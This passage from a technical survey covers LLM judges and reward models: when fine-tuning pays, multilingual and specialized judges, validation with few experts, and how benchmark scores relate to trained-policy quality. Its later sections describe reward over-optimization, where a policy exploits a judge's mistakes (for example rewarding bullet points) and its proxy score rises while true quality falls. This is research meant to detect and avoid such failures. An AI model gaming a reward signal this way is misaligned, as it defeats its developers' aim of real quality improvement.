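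Together AI kept its test items out of training, but it drew both the training and test sets from RewardBench 2. The tuned model could therefore have learned patterns in that benchmark that GPT-5.2 may never have seen. The test is fair for a company whose future items will resemble its training items, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about judging.

Kev-4B's training data is published, so outsiders can check whether it includes a given benchmark. Subramanian could therefore treat every benchmark as new to Kev-4B, but nobody outside TypeSafe can check this for Jev.

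Prompted frontier models may have an unfair advantage too. JudgeBench takes its questions from older public test sets, so GPT-5.6 or Opus may have seen some of them with their answers. That would help both models as judges and help GPT-5.6 write correct references. The safest comparison uses recently collected, unpublished requests and answers.

### When fine-tuning still pays

Low prices for prompted models have weakened the cost argument for training a judge. Zhu and colleagues paid about $4,000 for JudgeLM's training labels. Even if the trained judge were free to run, it would have to replace about 300,000 judgments by Opus, 590,000 by GPT-5.6 with reasoning, or nearly 14 million by Haiku to recover that sum. It would also have to be as accurate as the model it replaced.

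Fine-tuning is most worthwhile for a narrow task that general models do badly and for which the team has reliable labels. For example, the version of FARE that Xu and colleagues trained further on code judged software tests about 22 points more accurately than prompted gpt-oss-20B, a relative gain of 65%.

Fine-tuning also makes sense for the first judge in a cascade, where reliable probabilities matter more than solving every hard item. Training made Kev-4B much better calibrated, but its cascade results show that a weak judge still passes most items to the next judge. For a team that wants a first judge today, pplx-decider is worth trying before training a new one.

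A prompted model that reasons is the better choice for difficult questions of correctness, and it can be an open model if the text can't be sent to an outside provider. Before paying for training, a team should test a prompted open model, with and without reasoning, on a few hundred of its own labeled items. Fine-tuning is worth considering if the best of those runs is too inaccurate or too slow.

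## Judges for other languages and specialized domains

A team that has to grade answers in Hindi or check legal summaries can use an English or general judge as it is, translate existing training data, generate new data in the target language or domain, or pay experts for labels. The best starting point is usually a recent general model with English instructions, because such models now outscore the multilingual judges of 2024 and early 2025 on most tests. Training is worthwhile mainly for small judges and for narrow tasks that general models do badly, such as grading literary translation. Even a team that does no training needs some labels from native speakers or specialists to measure how good its judge is.

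### How much accuracy judges lose outside English

For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed items that people found badly translated. This left about 2,870 pairs per language. Generative judges scored 3% lower on average than in English, and scalar reward models scored more than 8% lower.

Scalar models also varied more between languages. URM Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew, while Gemma 2 9B, a prompted model of about the same size, stayed between 74.3% and 77.8% in all 23 languages. Scores fell least on reasoning items, probably because code and equations look much the same in any language.

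These figures may be too optimistic for smaller languages. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Translation* that none of the 23 languages is low-resource, a term for languages with little text available for training.

The results for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, are much worse. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares prompted judges with native speakers. The judges' scores correlated with the native speakers' at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for language correctness, which is not significantly different from zero. On language correctness, the judges ranked a GPT-2 model above the 8B YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers ranked them the other way round. The judges also used less of the scale. Their average scores for the models ran from 1.89 to 2.89, compared with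 1.16 to 3.82 for native speakers, so a pass mark that works for human scores would not work for the judges' scores.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve prompted judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including Urdu and Yoruba. Annotators compared the answers on five criteria, such as truthfulness and naturalness. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the labels, but always giving the most common label would match 66.0%, largely because 95% of the safety labels are ties. The gap in F1 score is wider (49.4 against 28.3). Qwen3-32B, an open model, had an F1 score of 46.5, almost the same as GPT-5. Small models often failed to give a usable verdict. Llama 3.1 8B gave one for only 74% of the judgments, and Phi-4-mini for 63%.

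To test judges that also process images, Laskar and colleagues translated English test items into 24 other languages, for a total of more than 60,000 pairs across all 25. GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh on the general part of this test. They report that cheaper models often do far worse in other languages despite strong English results, but their clearest example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was about as weak in English (40.2%) as on average (40.8%).

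### Translating the training data

In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained Hercule, a set of pointwise judges based on Llama 3.1 8B. Each grades answers in one of six languages: Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu or Urdu. GPT-4o translated the requests and answers in the original Prometheus data, while the rubrics, critiques and reference answers stayed in English. People checked 100 translations per language and found fewer than 5% invalid.

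Keeping the references in English is practical because good references are easier to find in English. It also did not reduce accuracy in French, the only language where the researchers tried both. Agreement with the correct scores, measured by kappa, was 0.75 with English references, 0.73 with French ones, and 0.67 with none.

Across the six languages, Hercule averaged 0.73 and GPT-4o 0.64. This comparison favors Hercule, because GPT-4o wrote the test answers to match target scores, much as GPT-4 had written the training answers. Comparing the trained judges is more informative. A Llama judge trained only on the English data averaged 0.50 and failed almost completely in Hindi (0.08), while one trained only on Bengali averaged 0.71 across all six languages. A team with no training data in its target language may therefore get useful results by training on another non-English language.

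Doddapaneni and colleagues also merged the six judges into one by averaging their weights. The merged judge scored 0.72, against 0.69 for a judge trained on all the languages together, which matches what Kim and colleagues found when they merged judges trained on different grading formats for Prometheus 2.

Hercule had two problems that could recur in judges built the same way. On reasoning questions, it sometimes solved the problem itself instead of using the reference, and its solutions in the low-resource languages were often wrong. Llama's tokenizer also splits some scripts into many more tokens than English, so about 20% of the Telugu examples exceeded the 4,096-token limit.

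The choice of translator also matters. For a Basque judge, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) translates the Prometheus data with Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 70B adapted to Basque.

### Generating new data in the target language

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, argue that new data works better than translated data. Their judges are fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Instruct at 3B, 7B and 14B and do both pointwise grading and pairwise comparison. The training set has three parts:

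- The English data behind Prometheus 2.
- 10,000 pointwise and 10,000 pairwise examples in each of French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests and answers directly in these languages, using Prometheus's 1,000 English rubrics, and wrote the critiques in English.
- 80,000 graded translations. For each of eight language pairs, Claude wrote 2,000 source texts and five translations of each, aimed at scores from 1 to 5.

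About half of the new pointwise examples include a reference answer, so the judge can work with or without one.

The tests cover 30 languages. MM-Eval consists mostly of text written by native speakers in 18 languages, while M-RewardBench is translated. The literary column shows the rank correlation between the judges' scores and human scores for translated book excerpts. For the last column, each judge picked the best of 30 answers by Qwen2.5-3B to requests in French, Chinese and Hindi. The column shows the chosen answers' win rate against the model's ordinary ones, so 50% means no improvement.

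| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench (English) | Literary translation | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 0.39 | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.9% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 0.15 | 54.3% |
| M-Prometheus 3B | 63.8% | 68.3% | 70.3% | 0.41 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.1% | 78.0% | 78.2% | 0.18 | 55.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.9% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 0.13 | 62.6% |
| Hercule | 49.2% | 65.1% | 67.9% | 0.35 | 64.9% |
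| M-Prometheus 7B | 69.7% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 0.44 | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 0.48 | 64.4% |

Training helped the 3B judge on every test. The 7B and 14B judges improved on MM-Eval, literary translation and choosing answers, but they scored slightly below their own base models on M-RewardBench and in English. (Hercule's low scores on the first three tests are partly a matter of format, since it never learned to compare pairs.)

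The best-of-30 gains are real, but multilingual data explains less of them than it seems to. Prometheus 2, which was trained only on English data, reached a 62.6% win rate, while the Qwen models without fine-tuning stayed below 56%. Ties may explain part of this gap. The judges gave whole-number scores, and Pombal and colleagues chose at random among answers that tied for the top score, so a judge that gives most answers the same score can hardly improve on chance. Llama 3.3 70B decided which answers won, so the win rates reflect its preferences rather than those of French, Chinese or Hindi speakers.

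To compare kinds of training data, Pombal and colleagues trained the 7B model on the English data plus one addition at a time:

| Added to the English data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.28 | 61.4% |
| Translated data, 3 languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 0.22 | 66.5% |
| New data, 3 languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 0.32 | 68.7% |
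| New data, 5 languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 0.34 | 66.1% |
| Graded translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 0.42 | 59.7% |

New data beat translated data on every measure here except M-RewardBench, which is a translated test. But Claude wrote the new data and the translated data came from GPT-4, which may explain part of the difference. On MM-Eval, new data in three languages scored barely higher than English data alone. The graded translations raised the MM-Eval score more, mostly by training the judge to detect answers that mix two languages.

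Praetor, the 7B judge for Chinese and English, was trained on roughly 947,000 grading examples, more than half of them in Chinese. Leng and colleagues report that Praetor reached a consistent accuracy of 77.7% on AlignBench, a Chinese test, compared with 66.9% for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 77.6% for GPT-4o mini. On Auto-J's Chinese pairs, it scored 50.8%, level with GPT-4o mini but slightly below CompassJudger-1 (52.0%).

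Leng and colleagues also mixed in 300,000 ordinary instruction examples, half of them Chinese, so that the judge would keep following instructions. Leaving these out lowered its average consistent accuracy from 65.7% to 63.5%. The same judge built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.1%, and they suggest Llama's weaker Chinese may be the reason.

### Newer general models overtook the first multilingual judges

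For *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They began with over 3 million public examples and had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B grade them in three ways: with English instructions and reasoning, with only the instructions translated, and with both in the target language. They kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, got it wrong at least once.

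Their results table includes untrained models, which makes it possible to see what the training added. IndoPref tests preferences in Indonesian.

| Model | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 84.5% | 80.1% | 68.8% |
| mR3 4B | 87.6% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| mR3 14B | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
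| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |

A prompted 4B model from 2025 beat the 14B M-Prometheus on all three tests. mR3 also beat its much larger teacher, but judge training added only 0.7 to 1.8 points to its 14B version, compared with about 3 points for its 4B version. A team that can run the 14B model therefore loses little by skipping judge training.

The prompt can affect a judge's score as much as fine-tuning does. On MM-Eval, Pombal and colleagues report 68.2% for Qwen2.5 14B before fine-tuning as a judge, while Anugraha and colleagues report 78.0% for the same model. M-Prometheus 14B, which is fine-tuned from that model, does not beat the higher score. Testing the base model with several prompts would help developers tell whether an improvement comes from training.

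All the mR3 judges did best with instructions and reasoning in English. Training is more worthwhile if users need to read the reasoning in their own language. In a study with 20 native speakers covering 12 languages, mR3's target-language reasoning averaged 2.78 out of 3 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.06 for untrained Qwen3's.

A newer judge, DIBJudge, uses mR3's training data but is designed to reduce the bias that "translationese", the unnatural style of translated text, can introduce into a judge's verdicts. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the 8B version beats both a judge built on the same base model and a much larger multilingual judge on M-RewardBench. Testing a judge only on translated text could miss this bias.

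### Specialized domains

**Literary translation** is the clearest case here of a small specialized model outperforming a stronger general one. M-Prometheus 3B correlated with human scores at 0.41, against 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for its own base model. Most of the benefit came from the graded translations, which raised the 7B judge from 0.28 to 0.42 in the comparison above. Claude wrote all of these examples, so expert labels were needed only for testing. General judges do well when the gap in quality is large. In Gureja and colleagues' tests of English-to-German translation, GPT-4o chose the better version in 95% of the easy pairs but only 61% of the pairs with similar ratings.

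**Toxic content** is a weaker case for specialization. On RTP-LX, a safety test in 27 languages, Anugraha and colleagues raised Qwen3 14B's F1 score from 78.4 to 90.2 with judge training. But the older Qwen2.5 14B scored 91.3 with only a prompt, so a team could have matched the trained Qwen3 judge by choosing a different general model. Judge training lowered Qwen2.5's score to 90.4.

**Final answers in mathematics and science** are easier to check when the correct answer is known. Answer verifiers such as xVerify and CompassVerifier are trained to decide whether a response's final answer matches the correct one, even when the two are written differently, such as 0.5 and 1/2. A verifier has to outperform both a prompted general model, such as the Phi-4 that Laddha and colleagues tested, and a simple program that converts both answers to a standard form. Its performance matters most on items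 the program can't parse.

Lynx specializes in detecting **unsupported statements** in answers based on retrieved documents. Its developers compared it with GPT-4o in 2024, so their results don't show how it compares with current general models. A team can test this on its own documents with fairly little work, because the grader needs only the document, the question and the answer. Some of the wrong answers in the test should contain a single changed number or name.

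Some expert judgments in **law** are hard to automate. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, includes a study of legal headnotes, the short summaries printed above court decisions. The judge's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as which articles of law the headnote covers, but only 0.07 on clarity and coherence. The overall correlation, which the survey calls moderate, is too weak for using the judge's score to accept or reject individual headnotes.

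For code, FARE's further training on 15,000 pairs is still a good example to follow, because automated tests can provide reliable labels. In law or medicine, where no program can supply such labels, training on expert labels makes sense only if the experts agree enough to teach a consistent standard.

### Validating a judge with few qualified graders

Expert time is the main constraint. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators took an average of 12 minutes per pair, including writing reasons for five criteria, and earned $25 an hour. At that rate, 200 pairs with one label each take 40 hours and cost $1,000. Doctors and lawyers would cost several times as much.

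At an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs, 5.5 with 200, and 4 with 400. Correlations are no more precise. Hercule's correlation with human scores in Bengali was 0.42 on 100 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.57. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.37, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

At least two experts should label some of the items independently, because their disagreement limits the score that even a perfect judge could get. Suppose each expert picks the truly better answer with probability $q$ and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

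$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If they agree on 70% of pairs, $q$ is about 0.82. A perfect judge would therefore match one expert's labels only 82% of the time. Against the majority vote of three such experts, it would score about 91%. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of a judge's true accuracy $t$ from its measured accuracy $m$:

$$t = \frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}$$

A judge that matches 75% of a single expert's labels would be right about 90% of the time. This estimate is too high if the judge and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, such as overrating longer answers.

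For scores, the ceiling depends on the average correlation $\rho$ between two graders and the number of graders $k$ whose scores are averaged:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Doddapaneni and colleagues averaged three native speakers' scores for each answer. The last row below gives the formula's result for their agreement figures, treated as correlations between two annotators.

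| | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with the human average | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Hercule with the human average | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Hercule's scores are all higher than the agreement between annotators, but this doesn't make it better than a human grader. Averaging three people's scores removes much of their individual noise, so the average is easier to predict than any one person's score. Hercule is close to the ceiling in Urdu and far below it in Bengali.

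Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions, which a team can fix. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called 95.1% of the French pairs ties on naturalness, but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. The project had 15 annotators for seven languages, so a few people's ideas of what counts as a tie could have caused much of this gap. The experts should label a trial set of 20 or 30 items and discuss their disagreements before the main labeling. They should then label the main set without seeing each other's answers or the judge's.

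A team choosing between two judges can save expert time by running both on a large unlabeled set and having experts label only the pairs on which the judges disagree. Pairs on which they agree don't help determine which judge is more accurate. Suppose the judges disagree on 150 of 1,000 pairs and the experts side with the first judge on 90 of them. If the judges were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. To estimate either judge's overall accuracy, the team would still need expert labels on a random sample of all the pairs.

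## Whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the trained model

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how a judge will perform in best-of-N selection, where the policy (the language model that writes the answers) writes N answers to each request and the judge picks one. For reinforcement learning, the scores help to rule out very bad judges but are a poor guide to choosing among decent ones. The policy stays fixed in best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning the judge's scores change the policy's weights, and the judge then has to score the different answers that the changed policy writes.

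### What the correlation studies found

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of best-of-N selection. They took 16 answers per request from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked with artificial preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the "golden" standard of quality, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, or proxies. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

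$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average golden score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized for the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the one optimized for the golden model. If these policies score 2, 5 and 6, optimizing for the proxy achieved 75% of the possible gain.

Only *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes to measure the quality of the trained models. Nine reward models ranked 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests, and the researchers used each model's rankings to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies.

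| Study | Reward models | Method | Measure of the result | Pearson correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | Average of seven tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average of nine tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three worst |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Share of the possible gain | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Share of the possible gain | 0.64 |
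| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |

The two PPO correlations for the 17 models can be calculated from the scores in the RewardBench 2 paper. The positive one depends entirely on three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately made bad by reversing the preferences in their training data. Among the other 14, higher benchmark scores were associated with worse policies.

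Nine of those 14 came from the same line of Tulu models as the policy and were trained on similar requests. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet their policies all ended between 59.5 and 60.7, up from 54.1 before training. The other five scored 65.8 to 72.6 on the benchmark, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 58.5. Three of the five started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and two were trained only on preference data with different requests. The same five also scored well on RewardBench and RM-Bench, so the mismatch isn't specific to RewardBench 2. The nine higher policy scores may look closer together than they should, because the paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, which leaves out any later decline.

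The 0.77 correlation found by Frick and colleagues is uncertain because it is based on nine reward models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine models, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. These models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the untrained one, including the policy trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

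The ranking of reward models also depends on which outcome is measured. Voters ranked the policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward third of the nine in that study, but a team that wanted a better coding model would have ranked the reward model much lower, because it preferred correct code to incorrect code only 44% of the time.

### Newer evidence from generative judges

Those studies mainly concern scalar reward models. Research from 2026 includes judges that write text, but each study compares only a few, which is enough to find counterexamples but not to estimate a correlation.

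*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of benchmark scores failing to predict the quality of the trained model. It compared RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason before its verdict, with Qwen3-14B, a general model. The two were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), RewardBench 2 (88.5% and 87.9%) and PPE's human preferences (65.1% and 65.2%). It then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

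Lai and colleagues blame correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro classified 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts as based on reasons that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge that picks the better answer because it has bullet points will reward bullet points once the policy adds them everywhere. The explanation is plausible, but the two judges also differ in size and training, so a single comparison can't establish it. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts that were badly reasoned from 40.0% to 46.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the same training lowered that share by about a percentage point.

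In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompted judges to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions. They changed the judge's output for each criterion from true or false to a score from 0 to 10. This made one judge, gpt-oss-20b, less accurate in all four settings, but the policies trained with it did better in seven of eight comparisons. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so this is only mild evidence that a less accurate judge can produce a better policy.

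Their results also show a better judge model helping. Policies trained with gpt-oss-20b beat those trained with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B in 15 of 16 comparisons between the same output formats. (The final grader, gpt-oss-120b, belongs to the same family as the winning judge and may share its preferences.)

Training with a larger judge doesn't always produce a better model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a probe, which reads a verdict from a model's internal state instead of having the model write one. The paper reports that a 1.7B probe trained a better policy than an 8B generative judge did, and that a judge's usefulness as a reward did not exactly follow its accuracy.

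### Benchmarks test the judge on other models' answers

A benchmark's answers come from a fixed collection of models, while a judge used in training grades only the answers of one policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much this difference can matter. They trained five reward models for a Pythia-2.8B policy, varying the share of training pairs that the policy had generated. They used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment.

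| Share of training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Most benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on answers from models other than the one being trained. A team that chose by this measure would pick the reward model in the last row, which was the worst at judging the answers it would have to score.

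Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the policy's own answers. Replacing the original RewardBench answers with the policy's own lowered the rank correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. The two studies' results probably differ because the researchers made their reward models differently. Reversed labels make a reward model worse on answers from any model, so almost any test set will reveal the damage. By contrast, reward models trained on different answers each have their own strengths, so the choice of test answers matters.

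Even a test on the policy's own answers goes out of date during training. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because the policy soon wrote few bad ones.

### An accurate judge can teach slowly

Most reinforcement learning uses the size of the gap between two scores, but accuracy doesn't measure it. For example, a policy might have three possible answers to a request and give each a probability of one third.

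| Answer | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Judge A ranks all three pairs correctly. Judge B prefers the bad answer to the fair one, so its accuracy is 67%. A basic training step changes the number behind each answer's probability, its logit, by

$$\Delta_i = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

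where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score, $\bar r$ the average score and $\eta$ the step size. With $\eta = 1$, judge A raises the good answer's logit by 0.007 and judge B raises it by 0.2. The probability of the good answer goes from 33.3% to 33.6% with A and to 40.3% with B. Average true quality goes from 0.500 to 0.502 with A and to 0.547 with B. The less accurate judge is the faster teacher here because it gets the best answer right and separates it clearly from the rest.

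Razin and colleagues measure this separation with the reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers and their mean:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]$$

In the example, the reward variance is about 0.0003 for judge A and 0.19 for judge B. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a proven lower bound that grows as $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$. If everything else stays the same, a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum time ten times longer.

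Multiplying all of judge A's scores by 25 would solve the problem in this example, so the researchers put every reward model on the same overall scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if its scores differ only among answers that the policy rarely writes. Different policies can therefore learn at different speeds from the same judge.

One test of the theory shrank the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their ranking. This produced a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained reward models. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate rewards. Across all the rewards tested, including ArmoRM's original scores, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on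 the policy's answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the flattened reward, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

High variance in a judge's scores helps only if better outputs generally get higher scores. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise as much.

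GRPO partly solves this problem by dividing by the spread of scores in each group. But this division also magnifies random noise when the real gaps are tiny, and it cannot separate answers with identical scores. Such ties may explain the result for scores from 0 to 10, since Zhang and colleagues found fewer ties with these scores than with true-or-false verdicts in all eight settings.

### The judge's score can rise after quality has peaked

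Every judge makes some mistakes, and the harder a team optimizes for its score, the more likely it is to end up with answers that benefit from those mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the golden standard and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As they optimized for a proxy, its score kept rising, while the golden score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the gain in golden score with

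$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain is 0.90 at $N=16$, peaks at 1.00 near $N=148$ and falls to 0.81 at $N=10{,}000$.

The reward models of 2022 were small by current standards, but the basic pattern has appeared again since. Wen and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with 8B models. As they selected harder, quality hardly fell under one golden model but fell clearly under another for nearly every proxy, although the proxies were about as accurate in both cases. Accuracy therefore didn't show which pairs of proxy and golden model would lead to over-optimization. Frick and colleagues found that many reward models chose worse code as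 the number of candidates grew towards 32. The collapse with RRM-32B suggests that written reasoning doesn't protect a judge from over-optimization.

Frick and colleagues trained with DPO and had the reward model rank the answers once, before training, so the policy couldn't keep searching for answers that the reward model overrates. Their correlation of 0.77 may therefore overstate how well benchmark scores predict the quality of models trained with GRPO or PPO.

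### When a higher score does help

The strongest correlation, 0.87, comes from best-of-N selection with reward models that ranged from very bad to very good. Both conditions make a high correlation more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always the best possible one for best-of-N selection, because selection depends only on which answer gets the top score. A correlation is also easier to find across a wide range of judges than among several good ones.

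Scores are also useful for rejecting judges in reinforcement learning. The worst of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and training with it cut the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

A benchmark predicts best-of-N results better when both cover the same subject. In the data from Wen and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while the correlation for accuracy on other subjects was at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of request also affects the others.

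Improving a judge may also be safer than replacing it with a different one that scores higher. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that better rubrics made judges more accurate and gave a stronger reward signal for training Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Given the RRM-32B result, a stronger reward signal is weaker evidence than a better policy, but here judge accuracy and the reward signal did improve together.

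For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading its weights. A team would apply that recipe to a model from the same family as its policy, using prompts like those in its own training. Their results support this for scalar reward models, but it may not hold equally for generative judges, which can fail through bad reasoning even when they share a model family with the policy.

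### Testing judges on the policy's own answers

Best-of-N selection is also a cheap way to compare judges before training anything. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such a test for three versions of a fine-tuned 30B judge. Each version picked winners from eight answers per creative-writing request in a tournament, which avoided several full reinforcement learning runs. A team can do something similar in four steps:

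1. Collect about 500 requests like those planned for training, and have the current policy write 16 answers to each.
2. Have every candidate judge pick the best answer, choosing at random when scores tie.
3. Grade all the answers with a measure that played no part in training the judges. Unit tests, known solutions and human labels are best. A stronger model can do the job if it is neither the judge's teacher nor a close relative.
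4. Calculate how much of the available improvement each judge captured.

With $S$ for the average independent grade, that share is

$$G=\frac{S_{\text{picked}}-S_{\text{average}}}{S_{\text{best}}-S_{\text{average}}}$$

If 40% of the policy's answers are correct, 70% of requests have at least one correct answer among the 16, and 55% of the judge's picks are correct, then $G$ is 0.5. A judge that picks at random scores about 0. Requests whose 16 answers are all correct or all wrong give no information about the judge, so a team with a very strong policy needs harder requests. If two judges' picks differ in correctness on 20% of the 500 requests, the margin of error on the difference in their share of correct picks is about 4 percentage points.

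With little extra work, the calculation can be repeated on random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 of the same answers to check whether quality keeps rising with $N$. Zhang and colleagues found that it did for their prompted judges, with an average gain of 7.8 points at $N=4$ and 17.2 at $N=40$, although the judge and the final grader used rubrics for the same questions. If quality levels off early or falls as $N$ grows, that is a warning sign of over-optimization. A pointwise judge's scores can also be used to calculate the reward variance and the share of ties.

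A good best-of-16 score doesn't guarantee a good policy. Of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest best-of-16 scores but produced worse policies than all nine Tulu-based reward models trained on similar requests. The test is therefore most useful for cutting a long list of judges to two or three. The team can then choose among those by doing a short training run with each, as long as it grades the policy with the independent measure throughout and stops when that grade stops rising, even if the judge's reward is still going up.

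## Using an open judge as the reward in post-training

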